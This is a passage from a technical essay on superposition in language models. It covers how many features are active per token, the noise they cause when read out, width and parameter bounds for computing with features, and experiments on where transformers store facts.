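Each position has its own vector, so a feature can continue from one token to the next only if attention copies it or the model computes it again. Luo and colleagues measured how strongly later vectors still pointed along a feature's direction after the feature had been active. They compared ordinary documents with text made of sentences from unrelated documents. According to the curves they fitted, this alignment 64 tokens later is about 26% of its value one token later in ordinary documents, but only 2% in the mixed text. Features last much longer when the subject stays the same, but this could be due to either copying or recomputation, since a document about cars keeps mentioning cars and could activate the same features each time.

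They then built an SAE in which every latent has a memory:

new state = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × new activation

Training sets a separate λ for each latent. At λ = 0.9, a latent keeps about a third of its state after ten tokens without a new activation, and at λ = 0.1 it keeps almost nothing after two. Most latents ended up with low values and responded to local wording. The 1% with the highest values tracked the subject of the text. A classifier using only these latents could identify the subject nearly as well as one using latents that the researchers had selected with the subject labels.

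About 22 latents received a new activation at each token, but the states had many more nonzero entries, averaging 476 for Pythia-160M and 560 for Gemma 2 2B. These figures are weak evidence for a large *k*, because most entries are small remainders. In Gemma 2 2B, the 20 strongest entries explained 68.9% of the variation and the 80 strongest explained 72.5%, and adding the rest made no measurable difference. Another method that Luo and colleagues tested on the same layer had about 3,700 nonzero entries per token but explained less of the variation. A count of nonzero entries therefore means little unless it excludes entries below some minimum strength.

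The same problem applies to summaries of the preceding text. Some attention heads spread their attention over dozens of earlier tokens. If a head averages 50 positions with 100 different features each, it could add as many as 5,000 features, each at a fiftieth of its original strength. Whether these count as active depends on how weak an active feature can be.

Luo and colleagues tested how much of a standard SAE's error comes from features of earlier tokens. Features active at the previous token explained 0.9% of the error in Pythia-160M and 0.4% in Gemma 2 2B, and features from further back explained less. They tested one earlier token at a time and allowed each feature to contribute only along its own direction, so information that summarizes many earlier tokens and is stored in new directions could still explain more of the error.

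### How large k probably is

For language models with at least a billion parameters, the evidence best fits a few hundred active features per token at one layer, with a plausible range of about 100 to 1,000. The best single-layer estimate is 200 to 250 for Gemma 2 2B, about a tenth of the model's width. Including rare features could raise it to around 400 under the assumption about frequencies above, and including weak or constantly present features could raise it further. Correcting for duplicate latents would lower it.

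The lower end of the range is better supported than the upper end. An L0 of 20 leaves over a quarter of the variation in Gemma 2 2B unexplained, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found worse latents in both of their tests when L0 was well below 200, so *k* is probably not just a few dozen in such a model. No experiment rules out thousands of very weak features, so the upper end holds only for features strong enough to noticeably change the vector.

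The range is less certain for larger models, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only models with about 1 and 2 billion parameters. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents on average. This is consistent with the range but doesn't confirm it, because the figure is only an upper limit and depends on the chosen penalty. Even 1,000 active features, the upper end of the range, would be only one in 10,000 of the features in a layer dictionary of 10 million.

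## What the stream's width limits and what the parameters limit

A vector with 4,096 dimensions could give each of a few hundred active features its own orthogonal direction. But any of millions of features may be active at the next token, so the model needs superposition, whose interference adds noise to every reading. The amount of noise depends mainly on *k*, the number of active features, and only slightly on *m*, the size of the dictionary.

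### Counting false readings

Suppose *k* features are active at strength 1, and all features have random directions of length 1. A linear read-out of an inactive feature i should give zero. It actually gives

aᵢ · x = aᵢ · a₁ + aᵢ · a₂ + … + aᵢ · aₖ

where a₁ to aₖ are the directions of the active features. As in the matrix memory, each term is about 1/√*d* in size with a random sign, so the sum is typically √*k* times as large as one term:

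typical noise = √(*k*/*d*)

An active feature gives a reading of 1 plus noise of nearly the same size, so a natural rule is to count a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5.

At a width of 4,096 with 100 active features, the typical noise is 10/64, or about 0.16. An inactive feature crosses the threshold only if its noise is at least 3.2 times the typical size, which happens about 0.07% of the time. But a dictionary of one million features has nearly a million inactive ones, so we should expect about 700 of them to cross the threshold, seven times the number of active features.

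With 25 active features, the noise is half as large, so the threshold is 6.4 times its typical size. The probability of a false reading falls to about 8 in 100 billion. The expected number of false readings is 0.0001 for a dictionary of one million features and under 0.1 for a dictionary of one billion.

| Active features (*k*) | Typical noise | False readings, dictionary of 1 million | False readings, dictionary of 1 billion |
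|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 700 | 700,000 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 12 million |

Making the dictionary a thousand times larger causes a thousand times as many false readings, but raising *k* from 25 to 100 causes about nine million times as many. The expected number of false readings is less than one only if *k* stays below about 45 for a dictionary of a million features, or below about 28 for a billion.

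The probability of a false reading falls roughly as e^(−*d*/8*k*), which gives a simple rule for keeping false readings rare:

*d* > 8*k* log *m*

Solved for the dictionary size *m*, the rule allows up to e^(*d*/8*k*) features, which grows exponentially with the width. The essay *some costs of superposition* derives the same formula differently. It assumes that two directions typically overlap by √(8 log *m* / *d*), but a reader pointed out that this is closer to the largest overlap in the dictionary and that the typical overlap is 1/√*d*. With the typical overlap, the noise on any single feature stays smaller than the signal as long as *k* is below *d*. The factor log *m* is needed only if we want no false readings anywhere in the dictionary.

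Noise also limits how precisely a read-out can measure a feature's strength. With 25 active features, the typical error is 0.08, which makes it hard to tell a strength of 0.5 from one of 0.6. The essay calls features in superposition "boolean-ish" for this reason: they are closer to yes-or-no values than to precise numbers.

The calculation treats false readings as separate rare events. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derived the exact distribution of the readings for random directions. For a vector of known length, the readings of inactive features are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, so the calculation is close to exact.

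### When the strengths differ

The best estimate of *k* for Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304, was 200 to 250. If 225 features were active at equal strength in random directions, the typical noise would be 0.31. About 55,000 of every million inactive features would then have readings above 0.5, so a model with these numbers can't work the way the simple example does.

One difference is that real features have unequal strengths. The noise then depends on the sum of their squares:

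typical noise = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²) / *d*)

In the Michael Jordan example, the seven strongest features contribute 63 to this sum, and the other 113, all below 0.8, contribute at most 72. At a width of 4,096, the noise is therefore at most 0.18. Raising the threshold to 1 should give about 0.2 false readings across the whole dictionary of 10 million features. Six of the 120 features are stronger than 1, and a linear read-out would miss the weakest of them about 1% of the time. The other 114 are still in the vector and may together affect the prediction, but this read-out can't reliably separate them from noise.

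The next layer also doesn't have to read the entire dictionary correctly. A neuron that responds to basketball needs to avoid false readings of basketball and perhaps a few related features, and the model may tolerate an occasional mistake.

Training can also produce better directions than random ones. Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. The same overlap could cause a false reading of "December" in a text about Christmas in July.

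### Representing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues distinguish two conditions that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the vector is a weighted sum of their directions, and linearly accessible if a linear read-out recovers each feature's strength with only a small error. Linear accessibility is the stronger condition and requires a larger width.

If a decoder can use any method, a width of order *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough to recover every strength exactly, whichever *k* features are active. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. The decoder picks the list of strengths with the smallest total among all those that would produce the vector. In the earlier example of three directions in two dimensions, the vector (0.6, 0.8) could be either the third feature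 alone or a mixture of the first two. The total strengths are 1 and 1.4 respectively, so the decoder picks the third feature.

The term *k* log(*m*/*k*) is roughly the amount of information needed to specify which *k* of *m* features are active. Specifying 25 features out of a million takes about 415 bits, and specifying 100 takes about 1,470. If each dimension carries a fixed number of bits, the width has to grow in proportion to that information.

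A neuron takes one dot product and applies a simple function to the result, rather than searching through lists of strengths. Garg and colleagues proved that linear read-out of *k* active features from a dictionary of *m* requires a width of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*), and that a width of order *k*² log *m* is enough. The two bounds differ by little more than a factor of log *k*. The dictionary can still grow exponentially with the width, but the width has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

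### Why linear read-out needs more width

The proof that a width of *k*² log *m* is enough uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/*k*, then *k* active features of strength at most 1 can change any reading by at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε. Once the width reaches a constant times (*k*/ε)² log *m*, larger overlaps between random directions are so rare that some choice of directions has none.

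It is harder to prove that no cleverer arrangement could do much better. Garg and colleagues consider a table with a row and a column for each of the *m* features, where the entry in row i and column j is the effect of feature j on the reading of feature i. The diagonal entries have to be close to 1, and the proof shows what goes wrong elsewhere in the table if the width is too small:

1. The table is the product of two matrices of width *d*, so its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most *d*.
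2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with a diagonal near 1 and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, every group of about *m*/4*k* features therefore includes a pair where one changes the reading of the other by more than ε/*k*.
3. Now draw a line between any two features that interfere this much. Since every group of that size contains a line, Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that there are many lines in total. At least one feature's reading must then be affected this much by 2*k* others.
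4. At least *k* of these 2*k* effects have the same sign. If those *k* features are active together, they change the reading by more than ε, so the read-out fails.

A threshold or an activation function such as f, which sets negative numbers to zero, doesn't avoid this limit, because it never reverses the order of two readings. If an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold can pick out only the input with the feature.

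The proof allows the model to read a feature along a different direction from the one it writes. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from orthogonal. Reading "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25) gives exactly the right strengths, because each reading vector is orthogonal to the other feature's writing direction. So features don't need nearly orthogonal writing directions. Garg and colleagues even describe a dictionary in which linear read-out works although all the writing directions point almost the same way, as do all the reading directions. If the writing and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1, however, each feature has one direction that is nearly orthogonal to the rest, as is usually assumed.

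### Any set of features or a typical one

The bounds of order *k*² are worst-case, because the read-out must work for every possible set of *k* active features. The calculation of false readings describes only a typical set.

If a million features have random directions in a stream of width 4,096, about 100,000 of them overlap with the basketball feature by more than 0.02. Any 25 of those 100,000 would produce a false reading of basketball if they were active together. The probability that 25 features picked at random from the full million would do so is only 8 in 100 billion, but a worst-case guarantee has to rule out every set that produces a false reading.

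Vompa calculates the width for the typical case by fixing the set of active features before drawing the directions at random. If there is no other noise, all *m* readings are within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ when

*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) log(2*m*/δ)

This grows with *k* log *m* instead of *k*² log *m*. For a million features, an error below 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, the formula compares with Garg and colleagues' construction as follows:

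| Active features | Width for a typical set | Width for every set |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3,800 | 138,000 |
| 100 | 15,300 | 2.2 million |

The widths in both columns are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. Vompa checked the typical case by simulating up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The failure rates were close to those predicted from a bell curve, especially when failures were rare.

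Ordinary text is probably closer to the typical case than to the worst case, because training can move apart features that often occur together and interfere. It matches neither case exactly, since its features are not random and it isn't designed to cause errors. Someone who searches for an input that misleads the model may find one closer to the worst case.

The limit on linear read-out also applies only to a single step, not to the whole model. Several layers could find the strongest feature, subtract it and then read the weaker ones with less noise. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement this general kind of iterative decoding, but the proof doesn't establish whether trained language models do so.

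### Reading pairs of features

A layer has to combine features as well as read them. In the Michael Jordan example, it must respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either name alone. This is a logical AND, the standard test case in the theory of computing with features in superposition.

Li and colleagues asked how wide a vector must be for the next layer to compute the AND of every possible pair of features. Each AND has its own neuron, which adds up the readings of its two features and compares the sum with a threshold. The required width is again of order *k* log *m*, but the constant depends on the threshold and on what counts as success. For a million features with 10 active, their formulas give approximately:

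| Requirement | Threshold halfway between 1 and 2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of errors is close to zero | 2,600 | 1,500 |
| All the outputs are probably correct | 2,200 | 1,400 |

The first requirement is stricter because errors occur in groups. If the reading of one inactive feature is very high, its ANDs with many active features can all go wrong at once. This may happen so rarely that the outputs are nearly always correct, yet cause enough errors each time to raise the average.

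A million features form half a trillion pairs, and a vector of about 2,000 dimensions can contain enough information for the AND of every pair. But each AND needs its own neuron with about 2,000 weights, so computing all of them would take about 10¹⁵ weights, and the number of parameters sets the limit.

### Counting the parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on parameters by counting the functions a network must be able to compute. Suppose that the same architecture, given suitable parameters, has to compute any list of q ANDs. Even if the pairs are fixed, the network could produce the answers in q! different orders (q! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to q). Two different orders need different parameters, so the parameters must have at least q! possible settings. Specifying one of these takes

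log₂(q!) bits

which is of order q log q. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the parts of the network are connected.

A network still requires on the order of q log q bits if it may be wrong on a fixed share of its inputs, below one half. To show this, Adler and Shavit count only functions that differ from each other on more than twice that share of inputs. The network's outputs are then closer to the right function than to any other, even with the mistakes, much as an error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a damaged message. There are still enough of these functions to require that many bits.

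If a network uses square matrices, with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers and bits per parameter, its parameters hold on the order of n² bits. Computing q features takes at least about √(q log q) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. With all constants set to 1, the limit is about 2 million features for 4,096 neurons and 28 million for 16,384.

The table below compares this with the width needed to read features. It uses Vompa's formula for 25 active features and assumes that computing uses one square matrix with 2 bits per parameter, about the capacity measured with the synthetic biographies.

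| Features | Width that is enough to read them | Neurons needed at minimum to compute them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,800 | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 5,200 | 119,000 |

Increasing the number of features a thousandfold increases the width needed to read them by about a third, while the number of neurons needed to compute them grows forty-fold. A network could also spread the computation over more layers, which adds parameters without making the vector wider.

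The bound applies to what an architecture must be able to learn, not to what one trained model computes. A single function with a regular pattern may need very few bits. For example, the list of all pairs in a fixed order is one function, so the counting argument gives no lower bound for it. The bound is also weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, on the order of q bits when the network may make some mistakes.

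Adler and Shavit suggest how the argument might extend to language models. They imagine training the same architecture on many random rearrangements of a text with r words. If sufficiently different rearrangements always led to sufficiently different models, the architecture would need at least on the order of r log r bits. They do not prove that this condition holds.

### How neurons can share the work

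The lower bound would mean little if no network came close to it. Adler and Shavit describe one that needs about √q log q neurons, only slightly more than the minimum. It gives each AND a random set of neurons, which they call an output channel:

1. The network reads the features from the input vector.
2. It sends the two features of each AND to all the neurons in that AND's channel.
3. Each neuron subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, so it stays active only if at least two features have reached it.
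4. The next step averages over the channel, combines the results into a new vector and removes small values with a threshold.

Channels share neurons, but any two channels overlap only slightly, so averaging reduces the noise from other ANDs. This works well if each feature takes part in only a few ANDs, up to about 32 when there are a million ANDs in total. Adler and Shavit use other methods for features that take part in more.

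The network gives exact answers, and copies of it can run in sequence without accumulating errors. Later work found output channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way. But the main version assumes at most two features are active. Allowing *k* active features increases the number of neurons by a factor of order *k* × 2ᵏ × log *m*. Since *k* × 2ᵏ is about 10,000 for 10 active features and about 10³² for 100, this construction can't explain a model with hundreds of active features.

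In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use each neuron to help compute the ANDs of many pairs of features, without assigning it to particular pairs. Each neuron receives a random sample of the features and responds if at least two of them are present. The next layer computes whether "Michael" and "Jordan" are both active by averaging the neurons that receive both. Some of these neurons may respond to other pairs, but this is rare if few features are active.

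Each such layer leaves a small error, and the errors could grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. With these corrections, a network of width *d* can emulate a logical circuit with about *d*^1.5 features at each stage, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 260,000 features at a width of 4,096 and 2.1 million at a width of 16,384.

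Adler and Shavit's construction comes closer to *d*² features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this to thresholding after each stage, which removes the accumulated error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the difference between approximate and exact answers doesn't fully explain the gap between published bounds. The constructions also make different assumptions about how the input represents features, how many are active, and whether the output has to be usable for further computation. Hänni and colleagues themselves think a layer can probably store and compute with about *d*² features, or 17 million at a width of 4,096.

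They also proved that a linear read-out can recover every AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. Being able to read a feature from a model's vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Counting everything a linear read-out can recover would include combinations that no later layer reads.

### Many small circuits in one network

A language model needs circuits that do more than compute ANDs. Suppose we want to fit *T* different circuits into one network with *d* neurons per layer. Each circuit is a small MLP with *c* neurons per layer. At most *k* circuits are active on any input, so up to *k* × *c* of their neurons may be active in each layer.

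If the circuits need more than *d* neurons in total, they have to share. One solution is to copy each small neuron onto several large ones and read its value as the average of the copies. The copies are arranged so that any two small neurons from different circuits share at most one large neuron. For the errors to stay small in every circuit on every allowed input, the number of circuits can be at most about

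T = *d*² / (*k*² *c*²)

up to logarithms. The network can merely store far more. By the earlier rule for avoiding false readings, with *k* × *c* active features, it can store the features of about e^(*d*/(8*kc*)) / *c* circuits. For circuits with 4 neurons per layer, 10 active circuits and all other constants set to 1, the two formulas give:

| Width | Circuits the network can run | Circuits whose features it can store |
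|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10,500 | 91,000 |
| 16,384 | 168,000 | 4 × 10²¹ |

The absolute numbers are rough because they leave out constants and logarithms, but the difference in growth is clear. Quadrupling the width allows 16 times as many circuits to run, matching the 16-fold increase in the number of weights per layer. The number of circuits whose features fit in the vector grows by a factor of almost 5 × 10¹⁶.

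At the smaller width, the 10,500 circuits have about 168,000 weights per layer, or 1% of the large network's 16.8 million. If all the circuits' weights were independent, they could never outnumber the large network's weights, because the large network would have too few to specify them. The construction stays well below this limit to control the noise.

### Why inactive circuits cost something

When a circuit is inactive, its features are missing from the vector, but its weights are still in the matrices and multiply whatever reaches them, including noise from the active circuits.

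With 10 active circuits and a width of 4,096, the active circuits leak into each inactive one with a typical error of √(*kc*/*d*), or about 0.1. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits can pass this error on to the active ones. A single inactive circuit adds very little, but thousands of them together multiply the error by about √(T*c*/*d*). For 10,500 circuits this factor is 3.2, so an active circuit receives a typical error of about 0.32:

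typical error = √(*k*T*c*²/*d*²)

The total number of circuits, T, appears in this formula even though only *k* of them are active. It doesn't appear in the formula for storing features, where an inactive feature contributes nothing to the vector.

If nothing stopped the noise, it would grow 3.2-fold at every layer, or about 340-fold over five layers. The construction prevents this by keeping each neuron's normal input slightly negative. The neuron sets negative numbers to zero, so small amounts of noise get through only where it also serves an active circuit. Error in the active circuits still grows, but only with the square root of the number of layers. With the numbers above, it would reach about 0.95 by the tenth layer, nearly as large as a signal of 1, so a network that deep would have to hold fewer circuits.

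These results depend on several assumptions:

- Only a small number of circuits are active on any input.
- Every neuron in an inactive circuit has the value zero and stays at zero despite a little noise.
- The weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.
- The large network is a plain stack of MLP layers and has no residual stream.

The last assumption is a major difference from a transformer, where noise that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless something removes it. A simpler design that gives each circuit a random part of a residual stream works for one layer, but its noise grows too quickly over several. A different arrangement might extend the result to transformers. The formula for T therefore describes how many circuits this design can run, not a measured limit of language models.

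Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied a related problem in trained networks. If features overlap, a weight that connects two of them also creates small, unwanted connections between others. The researchers trained a network to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions and repeated the training from a different random start. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the unwanted connections in one were unrelated to those in the other, as we would expect if they are by-products of the overlap.

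Olah and colleagues see similar patterns in a small one-layer language model. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text, some unwanted connections to output words are as large as some useful ones, so ignoring the small connections wouldn't separate the two kinds. The researchers call their results very preliminary.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

The constructions show what weights could do, but training might find different weights. A small trained network studied by Braun and colleagues appeared to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixture of the inputs in its target outputs. The network did better by reproducing this mixture, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixture.

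*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a different result with a different training objective. Networks are usually trained to reduce the square of their errors, and they can do well on that measure by computing some functions accurately and neglecting the rest. The new objective uses the fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily, and the network trained on it learned all 100 functions about equally well. Since there were more functions than neurons, some neurons must have contributed to more than one function.

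*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network trained to compute the ANDs of all pairs and finds dense circuits, so solutions with sparse connections aren't the only possible ones. These experiments suggest that training can produce computation in superposition, but that the task and the objective strongly affect whether it does and what form it takes.

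## Experiments that change stored knowledge and width separately

In the theory, the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, and the width limits how many features it can carry and read at one position. The two grow together in ordinary models, because doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples its weights. Researchers have varied them separately by training small models on artificial facts and by building architectures that enlarge the weights, the residual stream or the amount of computation while leaving the other two nearly unchanged.

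### The narrowest model that knows every fact

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest width at which a transformer can memorise every fact in a list. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Each entity has one object for each of three relations, chosen at random from all the entities. The number of facts, *N*, is therefore three times the number of entities, and ranges from 45 to 49,920. Every entity and relation is a single token. The model reads a subject and a relation and has to rank the right object first.

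The models have one layer, with one attention head and an MLP. For each list, the researchers started at a width of 32, halved it until training failed, and then searched for the smallest width at which training succeeded. Training counted as successful only if the model got every fact right for 50 steps in a row. Each run went through the list at most 40,000 times, and the researchers tried at least 120 combinations of training settings, each with three random starts.

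The smallest width rose from 3.3 for 45 facts (an average over the random starts) to 19 for 49,920 facts. The curve that fits best is

*d* = 2.756 log(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09

with the natural logarithm. For long lists, doubling the number of facts adds only about 1.9 dimensions. Basareh and colleagues tested this curve against several others by asking whether each one misses the measured widths by more than the differences between random starts can explain. A p-value below 0.05 rejects the curve:

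| Curve | Width it gives for 49,920 facts (measured: 19) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm with an offset | 19.7 | 0.67 |
| Plain logarithm | 18.1 | 0.0009 |
| Power law, *d* = 1.38 *N*^0.259 | 22.7 | 0.00003 |
| Straight line | 30.4 | far below 0.00001 |

The test also rejects a power law with an offset, but it rejects neither power law when it uses only lists of up to 6,240 facts. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer OLMo-3 architecture, which needed a width of only 6 for 6,240 facts, compared with about 14 for the first architecture. They didn't try longer lists with OLMo-3, so a power law remains possible for that architecture.

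The result also depends on careful training. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width grew much faster, roughly as *N*^0.75.

### Where those models keep the facts

Basareh and colleagues describe their result as capacity that grows exponentially with width. But the width is not the only thing that grows. A longer list has more entities, each entity needs its own row of *d* numbers in the embedding table, and the table soon contains nearly all of the model's parameters:

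| Facts | Smallest width | Embedding table's share of all parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 2.18 |

With 1,560 or more facts, total storage stays between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the 2 bits measured with the synthetic biographies. So the models don't need fewer parameters per fact as they get wider.

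The largest model has about 321,000 parameters, and only 4,617 of them are outside the table. If those stored all the facts, each would have to hold about 152 bits, several times as many as a computer uses to store one parameter, so most of the facts must be in the table.

This also explains why the width grows with the logarithm of the number of entities. With 16,640 entities, picking one object takes about 14 bits, so the three facts about an entity take about 42 bits. At 2.18 bits per number, a row needs about 19 numbers to hold them, which is the width that Basareh and colleagues measured. Doubling the number of entities makes each answer one bit longer and each row slightly wider. The experiment provides little evidence about how many facts one vector can hold, because each entity has three facts regardless of the number of entities.

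### The same number of facts about fewer entities

Another of their experiments does change it. Basareh and colleagues kept *N* at 9,216 and varied the number of relations, from 9,216 entities with one fact each to 96 entities with 96 facts each. The smallest width rose from 6 to about 46 and then fell slightly:

| Relations | Entities | Bits about each entity | Smallest width | Width expected at 2 bits per parameter |
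|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,216 | 13 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 35 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 576 | 147 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
| 32 | 288 | 261 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| 64 | 144 | 459 | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| 96 | 96 | 632 | 45.0 | 42.4 |

The width appears to follow the amount the model must be able to read from one entity's vector at the top of the table, but not further down. With one relation and with three, the vector holds slightly more than 2 bits per dimension, as in the main experiment. Between 32 and 96 relations, the information about each entity more than doubles while the width barely changes. With 96 relations, the vector would have to hold 14 bits per dimension to store everything about its entity.

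The last column, which isn't in the paper, is a test of a simpler explanation. It gives the width the model needs if we assume only that all its parameters, inside and outside the table, together store 2 bits each. The calculated widths are within 9% of every measured width, and they also fall at the end. These models have a single layer whose MLP is always four times the width, so the only way to give them more parameters is to make them wider. With fewer entities, the table shrinks, and the rest of the model has to grow to compensate. About 1% of the parameters are outside the table with one relation, and about 74% are with 96 relations.

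As the number of relations changes, the vocabulary also shrinks from 9,217 tokens to 192, and an answer shrinks from 13 bits to under 7, because there are fewer entities to choose from. No run kept the vocabulary fixed while changing the number of relations. Basareh and colleagues point out that they haven't tested whether the width still grows logarithmically with *N* when the table has a fixed size. A language model's table has a fixed size, since its vocabulary doesn't grow as it learns more facts.

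The depth test holds the width at 8 and adds layers. One layer could memorise 730 facts and 16 layers could memorise 4,850. The table grew here as well, and storage works out at 1.9 to 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth. Deeper models needed more of the training budget to succeed, so longer training might raise their numbers. Still, adding parameters let a model with a stream of only eight dimensions memorise more than six times as many facts.

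### Learned and random entity vectors

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much factual recall depends on the subjects' vectors. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations, each of which matched subjects to answers at random. They compared a version that could learn the subjects' vectors with one that kept these vectors at their random starting values and trained only the other weights.

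With learned vectors, a width of 128 was enough for perfect recall at every number of relations tested, while frozen random vectors required a width of 512 for perfect recall with 16 relations.

The width each version needs also grows differently with the number of subjects. The researchers fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest width that reached 95% accuracy. With learned vectors, this width grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had 64 neurons, and roughly with the square root of that number when the MLP had 4*d* neurons.

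Counting weights explains these rates. If the vectors are random, the facts have to go into the other weights. An MLP with 64 neurons has 128*d* weights, so *d* must grow as fast as the number of facts. An MLP with 4*d* neurons has 8*d*² weights, so *d* can grow with the square root of that number. Learned vectors avoid this growth in width because their table gains a row with every subject. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their construction with learned vectors needs a similar total number of parameters, but it keeps the facts in rows the model looks up instead of weights it multiplies by.

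### An MLP that selects the answer

If the subject's vector already contains the answers, the MLP only has to select the right one, rather than retrieve it from its own weights as in a memory of keys and values. In the construction that Ravfogel and colleagues use for their proof, each subject's vector consists of blocks, one per relation, and each block contains a code for one answer. The vector for Marie Curie might have "Warsaw" in the birthplace block and "physicist" in the occupation block. For a query about her occupation, the MLP can push every number in the birthplace block below zero, where its nonlinear step removes them, and let the occupation block through, using the same weights as for every other subject.

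Each block must be long enough for all the possible answers to be distinguishable, so the width grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the construction needs at least about 800 dimensions. Trained models succeeded with 128 or fewer, so they pack the answers more tightly than the construction does.

Three tests suggest that the trained models work in a similar way. A separate linear map for each relation recovered the right answer from the learned subject vectors almost perfectly, even for subjects the researchers had not used to fit the map. With frozen vectors, the same test did no better than chance. When the researchers altered a vector to encode a different answer for one relation, the model gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its answers for the others.

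The last test used an entirely new set of random facts and subject vectors calculated to encode them. The MLP recalled a substantial share of these facts without any training on them. In the earlier experiment by Garcia and colleagues, exchanging the MLP changed a model's knowledge of books and authors, whereas here exchanging the subject vectors changes which facts the model recalls. Where a model stores facts evidently depends on which of its weights can learn them.

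The mistakes of models that are too narrow are the best evidence about width. With 16 relations, accuracy was 13% at a width of 32, 59% at 48 and 99% at 64. At a width of 48, 84% of the wrong answers were correct answers to another question about the same subject, such as a birthplace in place of an occupation, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. The right answer was typically the model's third choice out of 4,096. The model has found the right subject but can't cleanly separate the 16 answers in its vector, which is what we would expect from interference. In a model with frozen vectors and similar accuracy, only 39% of the errors were of this kind.

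So the width can limit how much can be read from one vector, but the experiment with 9,216 facts doesn't isolate this limit. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the MLP is large enough to store many of the facts itself, so the vector doesn't have to contain them all. Ravfogel and colleagues, by contrast, had many subjects and few relations, so the table was always much larger than the MLP.

The difference between stored knowledge and width is clearer when questions take several steps to answer. "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" chains two relations. Suppose a model has 16 relations and must answer questions that chain four. A vector that contained every possible answer in advance would need room for 16⁴, or 65,536, of them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the model can instead keep the facts in wide MLPs and look up one step per layer. It can also write each intermediate answer into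 the text, where the new token brings its own vector with its own 16 facts. In their experiments with a width of 256, models that wrote out the steps answered four-step questions almost perfectly, while models that had to answer at once did much worse as the number of steps and relations grew.

Real language models can't keep one row per entity, because most names consist of several tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to read answers from the vector at the last token of a name, using facts from Wikipedia that the models knew. In two Llama models and one Qwen model, a linear map ranked the first token of the answer above every other token in the vocabulary for 53% to 55% of the facts. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%. The method worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers, and much less well at the start. This agrees with the account of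 recall in which earlier layers add attributes to a name, but it doesn't show that the models use this linear structure to answer.

### Experts: more weights at the same width

Mixture-of-experts models have many more weights than they use for any one token. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained such a model and an ordinary one in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Both have 30 layers and a width of 2,560, use 3.8 billion parameters per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens of text. The ordinary model has 4.1 billion parameters in total. The mixture-of-experts model has 26.7 billion, because each layer has 72 experts and uses six of them for each token, plus two more that it uses for every token.

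With 6.5 times the parameters and the same width, the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 33.0 to 48.8. The model can therefore store more knowledge without a wider residual stream. The extra parameters also improved results on other tasks. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.5 to 58.4, and the score on DROP, a reading test that supplies the relevant text, rose from 41.6 to 55.7. Experts can store skills as well as facts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the added capacity went to facts.

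### Trainable memory layers

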